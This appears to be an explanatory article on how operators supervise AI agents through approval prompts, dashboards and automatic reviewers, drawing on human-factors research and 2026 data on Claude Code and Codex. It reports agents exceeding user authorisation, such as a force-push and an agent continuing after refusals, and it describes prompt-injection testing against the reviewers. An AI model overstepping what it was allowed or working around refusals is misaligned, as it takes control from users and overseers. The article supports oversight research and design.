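# Operator interfaces for supervising AI agents: approval cards, dashboards, notifications, voice and heads-up displays

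## What it means to supervise an AI agent through an interface

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. The person responsible for it while it works is its operator, who may be a trained professional or someone who typed a request into an app. Operators mostly see the agent's work through an interface, a set of screens, messages, sounds and buttons that shows part of what the agent is doing and gives them some ways to change it. Some interfaces appear in a window on a computer screen. Others speak aloud or use a heads-up display (HUD), which lays information over the operator's view so that they don't have to look away. Engineers and psychologists studied how people supervise automated systems through interfaces in power stations, chemical plants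 and cockpits for decades before language-model agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

### An invoice job

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to match March's 214 supplier invoices against the bank statement and email the result to the firm's outside auditor. The agent opens the invoice folder with a tool call, which is one action that an agent requests. It makes another call to read the bank statement and several dozen more to compare amounts. Each call adds a line to the action stream, the running record of what the agent has done and said, which developers also call a trace. The bookkeeper could read along but has to answer the phone.

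Twenty minutes later, 212 invoices match and two do not. The software lets the agent read files freely but holds outgoing email, so the bookkeeper gets an approval card, a message that shows a proposed action and holds it until the operator accepts or refuses. Coding tools call this a permission prompt. The card shows the auditor's address, a subject line, a four-sentence email and the name of an attachment, "March reconciliation". Because the bookkeeper is now working in another window, the system also sends a proactive notification, an unasked message that brings the operator back to the agent. With ten such jobs running, the bookkeeper would probably start from a dashboard, a screen that summarises the state of one or more agents and marks those that need attention. The interface also has a stop control, which halts an agent that is already acting. It may be a button or the word "stop"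 typed into the chat.

Suppose the agent copied the staff list into its workbook to check who had signed off each payment, so the second sheet of the attachment holds every employee's salary and bank details. Everything on the card is still true, including the address and the file name. As far as the software can record, a bookkeeper who presses "approve" has reviewed the action, but they have also sent those details outside the firm.

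### Approving and watching

With an approval card, the agent does nothing consequential until a person agrees to it. The alternative is to let the agent run, watch its activity in a stream or dashboard, and step in when something looks wrong.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) recounts how they built the scale by assigning verbs such as "selects", "approves" and "tells" to either the person or the computer. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. At level seven it does the whole job and reports afterwards. The bookkeeper's agent works at more than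 one level in a single session, since it reads files without asking but sends email only with permission.

The agent waits for approval, so the operator has time to decide, but has to make many small, disconnected judgements. Each card interrupts other work, and the operator has to reconstruct what the agent was doing to understand the request. People scrutinise requests less as they answer many similar ones, a decline called approval fatigue. Cards also show actions one at a time, while the harm may come from a combination. For example, copying a staff list into a scratch workbook and emailing a reconciliation to an auditor are each harmless, but if the reconciliation is in that workbook, the auditor also receives the staff list.

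Watching, by contrast, lets the operator see the whole sequence, including the moment when the staff list went into the workbook, but only if they are looking as each step happens. The operator has to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing is wrong, then act fast when something is, because the agent continues unless stopped and an email takes about a second to send.

Sheridan called the wider arrangement supervisory control. The idea grew out of a problem with remote manipulators in the 1960s. An operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm on the Moon waits nearly three seconds to see the effect of each movement, so it makes sense to give a computer at the far end a short-term goal and let it handle the movements itself. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), Sheridan divided the human's part into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it,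 intervening, and learning from the result. The bookkeeper did the planning and the teaching in one sentence. This is the great convenience of language-model agents, but it makes monitoring harder, because a one-sentence instruction gives the person very little to compare the agent's behaviour against.

Technology companies often describe approval as keeping a "human in the loop". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the phrase more strictly. For Kaber and Endsley, an operator is in the loop only when exercising direct, real-time control. An operator who monitors for a critical event, or who accepts and rejects a computer's actions, is out of the loop. They call the latter job "passive information processing". By that standard, the bookkeeper with the card is as much out of the loop as a colleague who watches the stream. Kaber and Endsley consider people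 poorly suited to both jobs.

### What counts as control

A button to press does not by itself give an operator control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced it to describe human control over critical decisions about lethal force. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that its theoretical and legal ambiguities remain unresolved. Puscas is more definite about the interface, which lets the operator monitor the system and deactivate or override it. Both functions depend on a usable design and on training.

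For an agent on an office computer the phrase can be made testable. An operator has meaningful control over an agent's action when four conditions hold:

1. The operator notices the problem.
2. The operator understands it well enough to choose a response.
3. There is time to act before the harm is done.
4. The control works, so that using it really does stop or change what the agent is doing.

A supervisor loses control if any one condition fails. The bookkeeper had plenty of time, since the card would have waited over the weekend, and the "refuse" button would have held the email back, but the first condition failed. A colleague watching the stream might have spotted the staff list and understood at once what it meant, but reached for the stop control only after the email had gone.

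The weapons debate also gives a reason not to rely entirely on the operator. Puscas lists three kinds of control: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may engage; limits on where it may operate; and control during use. The office equivalent of the first two is an agent that has no access to the staff list, a protection that works even if nobody notices a problem. Supervision has to cover whatever such limits don't. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

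### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the four conditions are hard to meet. It is mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers keep temperatures and pressures steady and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest one, rescuing the process when the automation fails.

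Bainbridge argues that operators need manual skill, knowledge of the process and a current picture of its state to take over from automation. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a year monitoring may now be a beginner. People learn how the process behaves by working with it and getting feedback, and they retrieve that knowledge badly if they seldom need it. A current picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry starts without that picture and decides on minimal information. A takeover also tends to come when the process is already behaving oddly, so it demands more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has declined.

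The computer is there because it does the job better or faster than the person, yet the person is supposed to check that it is doing the job properly. If it weighs more factors, more quickly, than a human can, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge at a more general level whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A bookkeeper who verified all 214 matches by hand would be in the same position.

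Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the failure. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An AI agent can hide a failure in the same way if it cannot open the right file and carries on with an older copy. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that where a person must monitor the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

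The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies these ideas to white-collar work, where agents do the job and a person watches in case something goes wrong. The analogy seems sound for skill and attention but is weaker for stopping the work. An aircraft cannot be switched off in flight, and much of the difficulty Bainbridge describes comes from processes that someone has to stabilise by hand, whereas many agents can be paused halfway through a spreadsheet without harm. She advised automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, manual shutdown only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, and an automatic response when failures unfold within seconds. Emails and file deletions fall into the last group.

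### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The standard theory of the first two conditions, noticing and understanding, comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who began by studying fighter pilots. She defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the invoice job, the operator would have to see the line in the stream that records the copying of the staff list, realise that the workbook is now confidential, and foresee that the agent will attach it. An interface can log and display every action without helping the operator understand what those actions mean or anticipate what the agent will do next.

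Endsley usually measures awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screen and asking people what was happening, what it meant and what was about to happen. She and Esin Kiris used this approach in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. There were five levels of help: the system did nothing, only made suggestions, decided and acted if the person consented, decided and acted unless the person vetoed, or did everything. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

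Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. People under full automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. The loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor automation instead of doing the task is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The result is evidence against the idea that a more complete action stream will solve this problem, since these participants had the information.

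In 1997, Kaber and Endsley tested a finer scale of ten levels, which split a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students cleared coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, with too many boxes to clear them all. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times for a minute each, and the student took over by hand. In the other two, the display froze while the student answered questions. Automation helped, as students missed the most boxes when they worked entirely by hand. They cleared the most when they made the plan and the computer carried it out, either alone or with them. They cleared fewer when the computer helped to generate the options. When the computer generated the options by itself, it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer chose among them.

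That last result ought to worry designers of approval cards, which offer a single option and a yes or no. The study tested students on a task with coloured boxes for minutes rather than months, and it measured output rather than errors caught, so it cannot settle anything about agents. But it suggests that people's effort is better spent early, on deciding what the agent should do and how, and that a choice at the end adds less than it appears to.

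*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley reports that in California tests, Google's cars (later Waymo's) went from 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 to 5,596 in 2017, where a disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode. With this improvement, the person behind the wheel had to stay ready over more than four times the distance for a disengagement that was still certain to come.

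### Attention and trust

Part of the trouble is sustaining attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, with most of the decline coming early, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. "Cannot" slightly overstates the finding, since the experiments show detection declining rather than stopping, but it is hard to base a safety case on a supervisor who misses a growing share of rare events. Forcing people to engage doesn't help much either. Plants used to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people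 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The obvious remedy is an alarm, which for an agent means a notification, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, killing all but one of the people on board. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and had not checked the settings by hand. An operator who relies on notifications likewise takes the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

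Trust in automation goes wrong in two ways that are easily confused, complacency and bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Automation complacency is poor monitoring, and it appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The bookkeeper on the phone, who leaves the stream unread because the agent has always been fine, is complacent. Automation bias affects decisions, when people follow an imperfect aid instead of their own judgement. It produces errors of omission, where the aid gives no warning and the person does nothing, and errors of commission, where the aid gives wrong advice and the person takes it. The bookkeeper would have made an error of commission if the card had carried a green "low risk" label and the bookkeeper had opened the attachment, seen the bank details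 and sent it anyway because of the label.

The difference matters for design because fewer distractions or a well-timed notification may help a complacent operator, but they do nothing for someone who looks straight at the evidence and still defers to the label. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. They also found that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent bias. They concluded that the two problems overlap, with attention at the root of both, so a real incident will not always fit only one category.

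### Misses and false alarms

Anyone who reviews an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. A miss is letting a harmful action through, and a false alarm is blocking a harmless one. The unsafe approval rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful proposed actions that reviewers approve. An automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, can make the same two errors.

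Reporting only one of them is nearly useless, and so is reporting overall accuracy. For example, a hypothetical batch might contain 1,010 proposed actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
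| Strict | 2 of 10 | 50 of 1,000 | 94.9% |
| Relaxed | 5 of 10 | 6 of 1,000 | 98.9% |

Accuracy and unsafe approval rate are each inadequate alone as measures of a reviewer, because a reviewer who approves everything has the best accuracy but catches no unsafe actions, while one who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but has in effect switched the agent off.

The strict and relaxed reviewers are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, separates this ability from the willingness to refuse an action. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful actions refused, F is the share of harmless actions refused, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the strict reviewer,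 H is 0.80 and F is 0.05, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. For the relaxed reviewer, H is 0.50 and F is 0.006, so d′ is again about 2.5, and the two differ only in how readily they refuse. If an experiment reported that unsafe approvals fell from five in ten to two in ten, but not how many harmless actions were refused, readers could credit a better interface when reviewers had only become more cautious.

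Because harmful requests are rare, 50 of the strict reviewer's 58 refusals were mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong that often has a good reason to relax, but relaxing lets more harm through. The right threshold for refusal depends on how serious each error is. Needlessly refusing the bookkeeper's email wastes a minute, while missing a harmful one violates the staff's privacy. Moving the threshold won't help a reviewer tell the good attachment from the bad one, though. The card would have to show that the workbook has a second sheet and what is on it.

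## Approving each command: permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a programmer's computer. They do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the programmer can, from running a test to erasing a folder. One session may involve hundreds of these commands. Both tools can hold a command until the programmer approves it, and in 2026 both companies published figures on how programmers use this control. They also built automatic reviewers to handle most of the approvals.

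### The prompt and its choices

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the programmer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It reads project files and runs commands from a built-in read-only list without asking. In Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a typical shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can choose yes, no, "yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`, or "yes, and switch to auto mode". The programmer can also add a typed comment to a plain yes or no. If a refusal includes a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working, but a refusal without one ends the agent's turn.

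For a file edit, "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, Claude Code writes an allow-rule into a settings file, and the rule covers every later session in the same project. Programmers can also write their own rules to allow a pattern of commands, forbid it or always ask about it. Rules match the text of a command, not its effect, so a rule for `npm test` covers one job, while a rule for `python` lets the agent run any Python program, which comes close to allowing everything.

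A permission mode sets what happens when no rule applies. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes six.

| Mode | What the agent can do without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files inside the working folder |
| Plan | Research and write a plan, with edits held until the programmer approves it |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic reviewer allows |
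| Don't ask | Only what the rules or Manual mode already permit; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Programmers can start bypass mode with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which Anthropic recommends using only in an isolated environment where the agent can't damage the host computer. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal when it recognises that a command would delete something like the home folder. A two-minute countdown runs beside the prompt, and if nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the command.

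Codex instead runs its agent in a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on which files and networks a program can reach. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It requests approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy that makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, and a "full access" setting that removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

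### How programmers use it

Programmers approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people think about plans but approve commands by reflex.

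The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, and if one in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, someone who wants a different design will choose "No, keep planning". Still, the contrast fits Kaber and Endsley's finding that people contribute more when they help decide what to do than when they choose at the end.

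Many programmers take steps to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure combines a drastic step, bypass mode, with one that can be sensible, since a programmer who stops the tool from asking about `npm test` has probably improved supervision.

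OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no checks.

Programmers give two kinds of reason for approving commands without reading them. The first is the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 105 of them to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The second reason is that prompts can be hard to judge. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup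 script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Users also report approval fatigue themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, as people seldom overstate their own carelessness. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one interviewee complained. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference that a tool can learn from, since the user may only be tired.

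### One dangerous command

Self-reports can't show whether people would catch a harmful request. Anthropic tested this and published the result in the August 2026 announcement that made its automatic reviewer the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, without changing the command that would run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared these answers with the automatic reviewer's decisions on the same dangerous commands.

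Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%) and the automatic reviewer blocked it 937 times (89%), so their unsafe approval rates were about 86% and 11%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
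|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the reviewer approved it, 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped. That is 6 more than with the reviewer alone (about 0.6 percentage points) and 800 more than with the tester alone (76 points).

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse those commands as any others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the reviewer misjudged were also harder than average for people.

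Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in a coding tool, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the swap was timed at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked through quickly, part of the drop reflects who was still answering rather than individual testers getting worse.

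Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before many prompts could have worn them down. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might prevent the 12-point rise in approvals that came later, but they wouldn't lower the initial rate.

### How far the result carries

One reason to want a replication is that Anthropic paid for the study of its own product and sells the computing that longer unattended sessions use. The day after Anthropic published its security claims, the programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

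The test setting probably made people look less careful than they are. Testers had no project of their own to protect and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment mattered. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But real work has pressures that a study lacks. One of their interviewees, who had three hours to deliver something, said "I'm not going to read anything."

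Because every test command was dangerous, the experiment also couldn't measure false alarms, but other figures from Anthropic allow a rough estimate. In March, its reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, which the company treated as harmless. Combined with the 89%, that gives a d′ (how well a reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones) of about 3.9. People refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If all of those refusals were mistakes, their d′ would be about 0.8, and if they wrongly refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, it would be about 1.5. These figures mix different people, tasks and software versions, so they are only a guide, but extra caution by the reviewer can't explain a difference this large.

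People do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action by hand blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language, and overreach was frequent enough to give them good reason to stay alert. Yan's standard also differed from Anthropic's. It classed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, and 88% of these participants allowed the call, perhaps because they were glad of the help. The 13.6% is therefore best read as a figure for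 programmers clicking through technical prompts in a long session, not for people in general.

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. At production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level.

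This comparison avoids the artificial test environment, but it has a different weakness: users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a production system, however good the approvals are. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so nobody can convert them into a rate of harm per session or per hour of work without knowing how often each mode leads to a flag.

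### How auto mode decides

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, although organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual.

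Each proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code applies the programmer's own rules. Deny rules block, ask rules bring up a prompt, and narrow allow-rules usually let an action through. Rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every `python` command, stop applying while auto mode is on.
2. Most file reading, and edits inside the working folder, go ahead without review. Sensitive files, such as the tool's own settings, are an exception.
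3. Everything else goes to the automatic reviewer. Its fast first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the fast stage flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

Because of the order of these steps, a programmer's own choices still matter. A shell command covered by a narrow allow-rule never reaches the reviewer. Ordinary edits to project files also skip the reviewer, on the reasoning that the programmer can inspect and undo them later through version control.

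The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for this. An agent's account of why an action is safe could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and a web page or file that the agent has read could contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, performance fell when the reviewer also received explanations and results, and when it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

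The restriction hides some evidence from the reviewer. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an evaluation of several such systems, reports that Codex's reviewer does receive shortened tool results and can run its own read-only checks. Codex's reviewer can therefore check more facts, but it also has to read more text that an attacker might have written.

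Anthropic's March tests show what each stage contributes.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubles the misses. Some of that change is because the second stage is more lenient. But d′, which measures how well the model separates good actions from bad regardless of leniency, also rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 on the real cases, so reasoning does help. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because wrongly blocking one action in twelve would bring back much of the friction that drives people to bypass mode.

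The 17% miss rate deserves more weight than its sample size suggests because it comes from actions that agents attempted in real use at Anthropic and that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. But the sample has only 52 cases, and if 17% means nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer treated that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The August experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it gave little indication of how the reviewer handles ambiguous permission.

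Outside testers concentrated on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts at prompt injection. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer on. The Claude result is limited evidence of auto mode's effectiveness, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, leaving the reviewer very little to catch.

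When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. The programmer gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return until the programmer approves one. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen. If the reviewer returns no decision, for example because of a fault, Claude Code blocks the action.

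All of these routes back to the programmer begin with a block or a fault, so the programmer isn't alerted when the reviewer mistakenly approves a harmful action.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone selects Auto-review. Auto-review doesn't change the sandbox and reviews only requests to cross its boundary.

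Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3, or 240 times as often. OpenAI puts the general reduction at a factor of about 200. The ratios depend on the task and on how strict the sandbox is.

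The programmer now has to decide on 3 actions in 10,000. The snapshot doesn't include the number of mistakes among the 713 approvals. On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. If it did equally well on real ones, and all seven denials were correct, it would have let through about one harmful action for every nine it stopped, or fewer than one among the 713 approvals. That estimate is reassuring only to the extent that the synthetic cases resemble the real ones. For prompt injection, the company reports 99.3%, which drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though it says most of these extra misses were not very serious.

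To measure friction, OpenAI checked how often Auto-review approved requests that users had approved, and found that it did so 99.1% of the time. This measure treats the user's approval as correct, although the same post lists reviewer fatigue among the reasons not to rely on that approval. In some of the remaining 0.9% of cases, Auto-review may have been right not to approve a request that the user had approved without checking.

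According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when an action is denied, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to find a materially safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes back through Auto-review, which takes the user's approval into account and may still refuse if company policy forbids that kind of action.

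The instruction against workarounds addresses a problem described by one of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed. This person had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped requesting permission but kept working, and the person could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses a request may object only to the command or to the result it would produce, but a yes-or-no prompt records both refusals the same way.

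### What is left for the operator

With an automatic reviewer, more depends on what the operator says at the start. In Claude Code, "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because the user has to name specifically what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. An instruction such as "don't push" does restrict the agent, but the reviewer rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic therefore advises a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Similarly, if too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox boundary narrowly rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

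People avoid committing to standing rules. Before the day began, one group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants approved 67% of the overreach in those prompts. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

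The operator still has to answer the requests that the reviewer passes on, and may answer them badly even if the reviewer sorted them well. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who had to judge every action. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending an answer, so participants couldn't see which requests the model had classified as out of scope.

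Even so, there is a case for sending people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a budget that each request draws down. Under its assumptions, referring more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, and the safest setting is to ask about fewer than all actions. This result is calculated, not tested on people, and it depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with it.

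Both companies tell users not to rely on the reviewer alone. OpenAI says Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". It never examines actions inside the sandbox, and OpenAI doesn't offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, so that it isn't necessary to catch every bad request.

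Anthropic's advice to approve commands manually for risky jobs fits poorly with its own experiment, in which people reviewing commands missed most of the clearly dangerous ones. The advice may still make sense if an engineer who switches to manual approval for one risky job reads more closely than a tester on the fortieth prompt of the day. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and even early in their sessions testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. Switching to manual approval also removes the automatic reviewer, so the engineer has to catch what it would have caught.

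## What an approval card shows: an experiment with four designs

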